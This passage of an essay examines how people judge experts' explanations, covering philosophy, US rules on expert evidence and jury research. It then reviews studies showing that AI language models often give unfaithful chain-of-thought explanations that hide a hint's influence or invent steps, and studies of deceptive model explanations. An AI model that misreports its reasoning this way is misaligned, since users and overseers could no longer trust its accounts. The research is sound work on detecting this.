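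One reply is that a reason can be weak without being arbitrary. In the table above, the recipient goes from 80 to 94 per cent when she learns that a second expert ran separate tests, which she doesn't have to understand. Goldman's answer to the problem about credentials is that some experts prove themselves by results anyone can see, such as curing patients or landing a spacecraft on the moon. If they train others, those people probably have some of the same ability, so a qualification can be evidence even for someone who couldn't pass the exam.

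Brewer is more convincing about how much a court may do with weak reasons. If the experts' credentials raise a juror's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, that change is rational, but nobody should go to prison because of it. In a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, the same change could decide who wins.

### When having to explain changes the work

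Brewer worried about the people who listen to experts, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, worried about how demands for explanation affect the experts. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had argued in lectures that people who must justify themselves in public tend to make up reasons. Nguyen built on her argument but thought the damage went further. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders can't understand, so having to explain themselves to outsiders pushes them towards reasons that outsiders can understand, which distorts what they say and sometimes what they do.

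A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, from some combination of its colour, its movements and the way it looks at her. She can't fully put this into words. Nguyen distinguished several things that might happen if she has to. Under *deception*, she does what she would have done anyway and invents a reason for the paperwork. Under *limitation*, she takes only actions for which she can find an acceptable public reason. Under *guidance*, she starts to use the public reasons to decide, and in effect goes back to reasoning like a beginner.

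Deception gives the recipient a false explanation of the expert's process, while guidance gives him a true explanation of a worse process. Suppose the paediatrician is right about 90 per cent of babies by eye and 80 per cent with a checklist that parents can follow. Even if the parents catch half of her checklist mistakes, they will accept 90 of every 100 diagnoses, and 80 of those (89 per cent) will be right. They now understand her reasons, but the diagnoses they accept are slightly less reliable than before, and the other ten babies have no diagnosis.

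An honest explanation of good work can also mislead people. Moore (2018) discusses the philosopher Stephen John's view that many people judge scientists by a "folk philosophy of science" that is very different from how scientists really work. In 2009, hackers published emails between climate scientists. John thinks such episodes can lead people to reject well-founded claims, because ordinary scientific practice looks like misconduct to them. They wrongly believe that dishonest scientists are much more likely than honest ones to write such emails.

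Nguyen did not want to abolish transparency, because he thought it exposes bias and corruption. He thought we can only choose how much to accept of the harm it causes and the harm it prevents. Hardwig's exceptions depend on transparency, since a patient can't object to the cardiologist's shares unless somebody makes the cardiologist disclose them.

Most of Nguyen's evidence is also about public targets. In one of his cases, members of Congress criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, the US arts funding agency, because plays it had supported sold few tickets. The agency could have answered that the plays were daring, but outsiders couldn't have told whether it had chosen them for that reason or out of favouritism. In another, charities cut staff they needed because a rating site rewarded low overheads. Both are good examples of distorted work, but a doctor who explains one diagnosis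 to one patient is under much less pressure than an institution whose budget depends on a number.

Experts' trained judgement may also be less accurate than it feels to them. Mizrahi argued in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts making judgements under uncertainty do little better than novices and are prone to much the same biases. Seidel (2014) replied that many arguments from expert opinion are strong, and that reasonable scrutiny of experts needn't turn into general scepticism. If Mizrahi is right about some field, its experts might do better work if they had to follow rules that they can state. The calculation about the paediatrician would give the opposite result if she were right 70 per cent of the time by eye.

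### How American courts screen experts

Courts have had to make rules about these questions. In the United States, a federal judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert, partly because lawyers have long feared that jurors believe experts too readily. From 1923, many courts used the test in *Frye v. United States*, which required that the expert's principle be generally accepted in its field.

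The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. It told judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. They may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it, but none of these is decisive. Judges were to focus on the expert's method rather than the conclusion, and leave the jury to decide whether the conclusion was true.

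That division soon proved hard to maintain. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed his exposure at work to chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers gave them massive doses. Animal studies are a respectable method, but the electrician was an adult, his exposure had been far smaller, and he had a different type of cancer. The Court ruled that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and need not accept a connection just because the expert asserts it.

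The ruling makes sense as a rule about explanations. A good method and good data support a conclusion only if something connects them to it, and a judge can sometimes see that the connection is missing without being able to supply it. Beyea (2001) thought that judges who expect science to be seamless logic put an undue burden on scientific experts. Scientists often combine several pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone, and a judge who rejects the pieces one at a time may reject a good argument.

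*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to every kind of expert, including engineers and mechanics. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that expert testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that whoever calls the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. According to the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the testimony deserved.

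None of this removes Brewer's difficulty, because most judges aren't scientists either. The law professor Erica Beecher-Monas argued that many judges neglected the science and used rules of convenience, and so excluded uncontroversial evidence and admitted baseless evidence. Faigman's *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* proposes bringing peer review into the courts so that judges get help from people who understand the subject.

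### Evidence from machines

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI system to reach her opinion. It does not clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert, for example through an employee who ran a face recognition program but doesn't know how it works. In 2025 the Advisory Committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as an expert's testimony. The committee was concerned partly that a program might have hidden flaws and that lawyers can't cross-examine an AI process. Lawyers can question a chatbot, but its answers are more output from the same system.

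The American Bar Association thought the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation feared it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A related complaint was that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this."

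In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. It revised the draft and scheduled an October symposium on whether any rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

The revised draft would ordinarily require a party to bring an expert to explain how the AI system "reliably produced the evidence". The judge could accept other proof of the output's reliability, such as test results alone, only in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters on the first draft wanted an expert in every case, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

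The phrase combines a process explanation with evidence of reliability, but an expert can have one without the other. One engineer might be able to describe every step from the photograph to the match without knowing how often such matches are wrong, while another might know the error rate but be unable to say how the program works. The second engineer's evidence would be more useful to a jury.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people affected by an algorithm's decision are better served by understanding why the decision is correct than by seeing the algorithm's inner workings. Asking for supporting reasons suits decisions where ordinary people can weigh those reasons, but in a technical case it would bring back the problem that Brewer described.

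### What jurors do with testimony they can't follow

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested when jurors rely on credentials. They showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The four versions of the trial differed in whether an expert's credentials were strong or more modest, and whether the testimony was complex or fairly simple. Jurors found the more highly qualified expert more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on what the expert said.

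Hardwig would have recommended roughly what the jurors did, although people sometimes cite this result as a failing. The problem is that the parties control how complex the testimony is, so a lawyer whose expert has a famous name but a weak argument has an incentive to keep the argument hard to follow.

Jurors may also miss flaws in testimony they do follow. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 people eligible for jury service a written account of a simulated child sexual abuse trial. An expert for the defence described a study he had done on the memory of witnesses. In one version the study was sound. In the others it had no control group, a second difference between the groups that could have produced the result, or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the result. People rated the expert's evidence lower when the study had no control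 group than when it was sound, but neither of the other flaws lowered their ratings.

Cross-examination can help jurors tell strong scientific evidence from weak. In *Individual versus Group Decision Making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had mock jurors hear one expert with strong scientific evidence and one with weak evidence. All of them heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard a cross-examination that pointed out flaws in the research. Individuals who heard about the flaws were more likely to side with the stronger evidence.

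The results for group discussion were less clear. When jurors who favoured the stronger side talked about things like the experts' credentials, their groups were *more* likely to reach the verdict the science supported. Apparently these comments helped jurors who were already right to persuade the others, and presumably they would also help jurors who were wrong.

Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 people who had served on juries in seven real civil trials (*Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, 2003). Unlike mock jurors, these people knew that their verdicts would have real consequences. They described weighing both the experts and what the experts had said. This is reassuring if they could identify what had influenced them, but their accounts may have been inaccurate.

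### What a lay person can still check

In *Kumho Tire*, a tyre on the Carmichael family's minivan had blown out, killing a passenger, and a tyre analyst testified that a manufacturing defect was to blame. He said that under-inflation or overloading leaves four kinds of mark, and that unless he found at least two of them, he would normally conclude that the tyre was defective. Few judges or jurors know whether that is a good rule, but they could still learn a lot about his testimony from his explanation.

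Laypeople could understand some of the explanation. The analyst had formed his opinion from photographs and didn't examine the tyre until the morning of his pre-trial testimony. This is a milder version of the blindfold example.

Another part was inconsistent. He claimed he could tell from small differences in wear that nobody had misused the tyre, but he couldn't tell from the wear whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Supreme Court thought a judge could reasonably question a method that was so precise about one thing and so imprecise about the other. Inconsistency is more informative than consistency here, because two contradictory statements can't both be true, whereas a careful liar can tell a consistent story.

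The analyst also had an answer to every objection. The tyre showed all four marks to some extent, and he explained why each was insignificant. Goldman's novice might have been impressed. But if he would have explained the marks away however clear they were, their absence couldn't have supported his conclusion either. Spee's judges made the same mistake. A better test is to ask an expert beforehand what would change her mind, and then see whether it does.

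Finally, the Court found no sign that other experts in the industry used his two-mark rule. Acceptance by other experts is the strongest evidence that a method is sound when those experts are rivals. Suppose that a rival would accept a sound method 70 per cent of the time and an unsound one 10 per cent of the time, while a friendly colleague would accept a sound method 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 80 per cent of the time. The rival's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 7, and the colleague's about 1.2. But a whole field can share a bad method. Astrologers who disagree about a horoscope, for example, still agree on how to draw one up. Battersby therefore suggests asking whether the claim comes from a reliable field before asking whether its experts agree.

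These checks carry over only partly to AI systems. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people now have to choose between rival AI systems on subjects they don't understand, much as they choose between rival experts. A language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection, so having a reply means very little. Bell also mentions *sycophancy*, the tendency of these models to agree with the user, which makes a changed answer hard to interpret. Consistency is easier to test in a model than in a person, since the user can repeat the question in a new conversation, where the model needn't have any memory of its first answer. Agreement between two models is harder to assess. If they learned from much the same text, they may share the same mistakes, and the second opinion may add little.

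## Finding out whether the explanation is true

A recipient who can't follow a source's reasons may still learn a lot from an account of how it reached its conclusion, but only if the account is true. In the example of the source with two methods, the source always reported its method truthfully, and hearing that it had used the sound one raised the recipient's confidence from 90 to 98 per cent. Suppose that it also claims the sound method in half of the cases where it took the shortcut. Out of 500 occasions when it says p, it now claims the sound method in 450. It really used that method in 400 of these and was right in 392. It took the shortcut in the other 50 and was right in 29. Her confidence after hearing the claim should be

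(392 + 29) / 450 = 0.936

which is less than half the rise she got from the honest source. The table shows what happens at other rates of misreporting.

| Shortcut cases in which the source claims the sound method | Her confidence after the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| One in ten | 97.0% |
| A quarter | 95.6% |
| Half | 93.6% |
| Three quarters | 91.7% |
| All | 90.0% |

In the bottom row she would hear the same claim whatever the source had done, so she would learn nothing from it. The surgeon who operates only at 95 per cent or above can use the claim if the source hides fewer than about a third of its shortcuts. If it hides more, she is back to never operating.

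These figures assume that the source is no more likely to hide a shortcut that gave a wrong answer than one that gave a right answer. If it admitted the 58 shortcuts that gave the right answer and hid the 42 that gave the wrong one, she would be 89 per cent confident in an answer it claimed to have reached by the sound method, slightly less than if it had explained nothing. Few sources know which of their answers are wrong, but they may well hide the shortcuts behind answers they doubt.

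The source needn't be lying. If it sincerely misremembers its method half the time, the arithmetic is the same.

### How well people report their own reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

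Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by remembering how they made them. In another of their studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Only some versions described the baby's messy crib, and the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. But 86 per cent of those who read the description said that it had increased the effect, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. If outsiders give the same explanation as the person who had the experience, a recipient could have thought of it herself, and she learns nothing new about the source from it.

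People explaining how they reached a conclusion can also name a false cause instead of the true one. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to weight one cord and swing it. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

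Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, so their results can't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. In the stocking study, for instance, a shopper who said that the last pair felt softer may have been right about how it felt to her, even though it felt softer only because it came last. Her introspection would then be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether the last pair really was softer.

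In experiments on *choice blindness*, people explain choices they never made. Researchers in the original study asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) recount in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that participants pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps. Otherwise, participants seemed to accept the wrong photograph and gave reasons for choosing it.

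Grassi and colleagues suspected that many of these people had noticed and were too polite or confused to say so. They ran two similar experiments on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when somebody is surprised. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they reported the swap, and some people said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. This is good evidence that people who don't report a swap haven't necessarily missed it, although a wider pupil doesn't prove that somebody consciously noticed the change. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people reported 18.9 per cent of swaps at once but 60.9 per cent at some point.

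The difference matters for theories of introspection, but less for someone who receives the explanation. If a person wants to avoid embarrassing the experimenter and so explains a choice she didn't make, her explanation is still false. She might have told the truth if asked whether anything odd had happened.

People report how they decided much more accurately when they are weighing a list of known factors. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers calculated the weights that best fitted their choices. For the average participant, the correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80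 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high for people who had used more than one. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately, but they did worse than the person who had chosen. So people apparently knew something about their choices that an observer couldn't infer. They were less good at describing the method they had used to combine the attributes.

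*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that such correlations usually ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 in earlier research. Experts may not be any better. In a small 1972 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues compared how stockbrokers said they used information with how they actually used it. The more experienced brokers had less insight into their own judgements.

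These results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when an influence is both noticeable and plausible. The size of a home is both, while the position of a pair of stockings is neither. A recipient can therefore rely more on what an explanation includes than on what it leaves out. If a doctor says she relied mainly on the patient's temperature, she probably did give it a lot of weight. But her not mentioning that he reminded her of her last patient is very weak evidence that the resemblance made no difference.

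### Changing the input and reading the reasons

Researchers can test an AI system's explanations by asking it the same question many times with small changes. Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers first ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint presumably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The usual score is

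answers that changed because of the hint and whose explanation admits it / all answers that changed because of the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the right answer to every example in the prompt had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the models had picked. Biasing the models towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

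In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

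*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a reminder of an earlier answer, and leaked information. The rate at which the models' explanations disclosed a hint's influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For reminders of an earlier answer, the rate was only 35.5 per cent. A model's family and training predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

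If the source with two methods hid its shortcuts as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid its use of hints, it would be in the "three quarters" row of the table above. At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate, it would be in the "one in ten" row. The comparison is rough because following a hint in a test differs from taking a shortcut in ordinary work.

The scores also depend on what counts as an admission. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of marking the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave a score of 74.4 per cent faithful. Adding a panel of language models as judges raised it to 82.6 per cent. The score was 69.7 per cent when a different model did the marking and the explanation had to treat the hint as a real reason for the answer. For one of the models tested, the score varied by 30.6 percentage points depending on the method. A difference of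 a few points between two models in different studies therefore means very little.

Users often see only the final answer and whatever explanation comes with it, not the chain of thought. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

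| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times, and none of its final answers mentioned it. The search for mentions was crude. It would count "the professor is wrong" as a mention of the professor, and it might miss a paraphrase of the hint. But the gap between the first two rows and the third is too large for these errors to explain easily, so someone who reads only the final answer is usually reading an edited explanation.

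### What a hint test can miss

An explanation that leaves something out isn't necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by having a model explain itself many times. With a professor's hint, one small model produced at least one faithful explanation in nearly 90 per cent of cases when it had 16 attempts. The model was apparently able to report the hint, though its single explanations had often omitted it. With two other kinds of hint, more attempts made almost no difference. The first result is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, but it doesn't help a user much, since she normally gets one explanation, which may omit the hint.

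A model can also pass the hint test and still give a false account of everything else, because the test covers only the one factor that the researchers planted. Barez and colleagues think a faithful explanation must satisfy four conditions. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on those steps and not on some hidden factor, nothing important may be missing, and the reasoning must meet normal standards, such as logic. They accept that the last condition is not strict, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

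Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. They found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its output described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That description of the process is false, or at least seriously incomplete. But carrying the one does give 95, so anyone can use the explanation to check the answer.

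In another case the explanation is no use for either purpose. A model had a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backward from 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce that answer. A reader who only asks whether such a derivation looks like mathematics will miss the invented step, though a careful check may find it.

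Barez and colleagues also checked how often researchers rely on these explanations. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 21.7 per cent depended on the explanation accurately describing what the model under study had computed. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40 per cent.

### Using the explanation to predict the next answer

A test that doesn't require a planted hint is to see whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the source will do next. If a model says that a patient has heart disease mainly because of his age, one should expect a different answer for a much younger man with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Other language models predicted each model's answer to the second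 case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 76 per cent with it, the explanation would score 20 per cent, because it added 6 of a possible 30 points. The real scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so even the best explanations left most of the errors uncorrected.

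On this measure, a model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than one from a different model that had given the same answer. The advantage is small, but it suggests that models' explanations contain something an outsider couldn't have guessed. The same was true of explanations from people choosing homes, but not of those from Nisbett and Wilson's readers.

About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations made predictions worse, leading every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the vehicle continue, and cited a "principle of not taking active measures." When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Someone who saw only the first case would have had no reason to doubt the principle.

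An explanation can also look better to people while describing the model less well. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to change a text, such as a film review, just enough to reverse their verdict on it. They then gave the changed text back to the model to see if the verdict reversed. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the researchers first asked the models to name their main reasons, the changes more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often.

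Users can run a similar test themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in other models and change the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code with parameters named "max" and "min". The names were misleading, because the code multiplied a random number by "max", rounded it down and added "min". For inputs of 10 and 2, the code gave numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30. This shows that the names caused the error, without relying on Gemma's own account of its reasoning.

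Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped an AI agent predict the results of such experiments. None did better than reading the conversation. The tools often detected the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never the connection between them.

None of these tests shows that a model's answers are right. If a model diagnoses heart disease in every patient over 60, and its explanations accurately give age as the reason, they will let you predict its diagnoses very well. They will also show why nobody should rely on those diagnoses.

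### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

In most of these studies, the researchers don't know exactly how the model reached its answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by training 720 small models to follow rules the researchers had chosen. The models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model's rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions with the true rule, some with a false rule based on entirely different information, and the rest learned no explanations.

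Another language model saw ten decisions, then tried to work out the rule and predict further decisions. The table gives the percentage it got right with and without the text of the explanations.

| What the models had learned to say | Ten decisions only | Ten decisions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0 | 81.8 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| A false rule | 75.0 | 73.1 |

True explanations added 8.8 points, and false ones took away 1.9, which is within the margin of error. The predictor named information from the false rule more often than chance would explain, so the false explanations had some influence. But the predictor could compare them with ten real decisions, which probably limited the damage.

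If these figures held elsewhere, a recipient who couldn't tell true explanations from false ones would still gain on average from reading them if more than about 18 per cent were true. At that point the average gain, 0.18 × 8.8, roughly equals the average loss, 0.82 × 1.9. Recipients outside the experiment may do worse. They may not have ten past decisions to compare with the explanation, and the false rules in Pando weren't chosen to fit the decisions that the predictor would see, as a salesman's false explanation would be.

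Looking inside the models helped a little when the explanations were false. Relevance patching, a technique that estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision, raised accuracy from 75.0 to 78.7 per cent for these models. With true explanations it reached 79.4 per cent, less than the explanations themselves achieved. Most of the other internal methods gave no reliable improvement. The models were small and their rules simple, so this was an easy test for the methods.

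### Whether a machine has reasons to report

So far, "the model's reasons" has meant whatever caused its answer, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine's explanation can give *reasons* in the sense that a person's can. A judge who says she reduced a sentence because the defendant was young is giving a consideration that, in her view, counted in favour of the decision. John Zerilli and, separately, Kevin Baum and colleagues have argued that methods for explaining AI systems can give explanations of this kind. This view is attractive partly because people explain each other's decisions this way all the time without knowing anything about brains, and leaving out the neurons doesn't make those explanations defective.

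Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explainable AI does not give a system's reasons on either of the main accounts of reason explanations. On the first account, reasons are states that cause or dispose somebody to act. Graff objects that acting for a reason also involves taking something to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how an opaque system's internal states could amount to that. On the second account, explaining somebody's reasons means interpreting her so that her decision makes sense from her point of view. Graff thinks this requires a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and an explainer who can correctly answer questions about why she thought the decision was right. He holds that opaque systems and the methods for explaining them meet neither requirement. He would call the methods' outputs causal explanations,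 and he worries that calling them reasons will lead users to expect too much and rely on them too heavily.

Someone on Zerilli's side could reply that people attribute beliefs and concerns to each other because it helps predict what they will do, and that doing the same with a machine could help too. GPT-5.2's explanation of why it didn't swerve gives that reply little support. It addressed why the decision was right, as Graff requires, but the principle it gave didn't predict the model's next decision. The explanations did better in most of Mayne and colleagues' results, and some human explanations would fail the same test.

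Who is right matters little to somebody deciding whether to believe a diagnosis. A lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung deserves less confidence, whether the mark was the program's reason or merely the cause of its output. Graff's warning matters more when someone starts to treat the explanation as a sign of good judgement. A doctor who mentions a patient's age can usually say when age wouldn't matter, but a program that highlights the patient's age may have no such understanding.

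Fluent explanations make this mistake easy. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked language models to make programs run faster and to tune the settings of other AI systems, and to explain their changes. In the first task, the changes worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were correct. In the second, the models diagnosed the problem correctly 30 points more often than they fixed it. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. Most of them explained why a change worked rather than how the model reached its conclusion, but a recipient who judged either kind by its coherence would have learned little about whether it was true.

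### Explanations chosen to persuade

An explanation can mislead even when every fact in it is true. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam describe how this can happen. In their model, the persuader and the recipient both see the data, and the persuader offers only an interpretation. The recipient accepts it if it makes the data more probable than her old interpretation did, and then updates her beliefs as usual.

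Suppose that an adviser wants a client to invest in a fund. Over the past six years it has done worse than the market three times and then better three times. The client assumes that one manager has been in charge throughout, and that he is equally likely to be good, with a 70 per cent chance of beating the market each year, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. Three wins and three losses tell her nothing about which he is, so she gives the fund a 50 per cent chance of beating the market next year. The probability of this exact sequence is

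0.7³ × 0.3³ = 0.0093

The adviser says you should ignore the first three years because a new team took over after that. If this is true, the two halves of the record come from separate teams, each equally likely to be good or bad. The probability of three losses is then 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.185, and the probability of three wins is the same. The probability of the whole record is 0.185 × 0.185 = 0.034, nearly four times as high as under the old story. If the new story is true, the current team is also 93 per cent likely to be good, and the fund has a 67 per cent chance of beating the market next year.

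The client's mistake is to judge the explanation only by how well it fits the record. If only one fund in 20 changes its team halfway through such a period, the better fit should raise the probability of a new team from 5 to about 16 per cent, and the chance of success next year from 50 to about 53 per cent. The adviser also saw the record before he chose his explanation. If the three wins had come first, he could have told the client to always judge a fund on its full record.

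Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that competition from a rival adviser needn't lead the client to the truth. The rival can win by offering a story that fits the record even better. He might say that interest rates meant all funds of this type were bound to lose for three years and then win for three. If so, the record was certain whoever managed the fund, so it tells the client nothing about the manager, and she goes back to 50 per cent even if there really was a new team. In their model, competition tends to push people towards stories that fully explain what happened and leave nothing to learn from it.

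Explanations of AI systems give a self-interested source similar freedom. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg and her colleagues distinguished cooperative from adversarial settings. An engineer who wants to find out why her own program fails has no motive to pick a flattering explanation, but a bank that has refused somebody a loan does. The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, and different choices can give different explanations of the same refusal. If one method attributes the refusal to the applicant's postcode and another to her income, the bank will probably send her the one about income. Since there is often no agreed right answer, she can't show that the bank's choice was wrong. The paper concludes that such explanations are poorly suited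 to meeting legal transparency duties when the two sides' interests conflict.

Danry and colleagues (2025) tested how well people resist deceptive explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*. People judged whether news headlines were true, then saw an AI system's verdict, sometimes with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also led people to believe false headlines and doubt true ones more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. This is a worse outcome than the one in the bottom row of the table at the start of this section, where the claim was useless.

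People found explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, which reduced the deception. This agrees with the experiments on puzzles, in which bad arguments persuaded almost nobody. But a deceiver can still argue validly from a false premise. "This study was withdrawn, so nobody should rely on it" is a good argument even if the study was never withdrawn, and a reader who can't look up the study won't discover that by thinking harder.

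### Checks that work on an interested source

When a source wants to be believed, a check on its explanation is useful to the extent that a false explanation is less likely to pass than a true one. Asking for more detail is usually a weak check, since a persuader can supply as much as she likes. Asking "are you sure that's how you decided?" is weaker still, especially with people like those in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who sincerely believed their explanations.

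A record that the source doesn't control is much better, because the recipient can check what happened instead of relying on the source's account of its thinking. Suppose the sound method always leaves an entry in a laboratory's log, and the source could fake an entry in only 5 per cent of the cases where it took the shortcut. A recipient who sees the entry should be 97.5 per cent confident, however often the source lies in conversation. Similarly, the client could find out about the fund's new team by looking up who managed the fund in each year.

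With an AI system, the recipient can change the input and see whether the output changes. If the bank had to allow it, the loan applicant could submit the same application with a different postcode, or a regulator could do it for her. If the decision changes, the letter about her income was at best incomplete. If it doesn't, she has learned only that changing the postcode alone made no difference in her case. The postcode may still have been enough for a refusal if another factor was also enough. The test works best if the system can't distinguish test applications from real ones.

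With people, researchers can instead give similar experts the same case with one detail changed. In the experiment with the forensic psychologists, the scores they gave depended partly on which side they thought was paying them. Presumably none of them would have listed the payment among their reasons.

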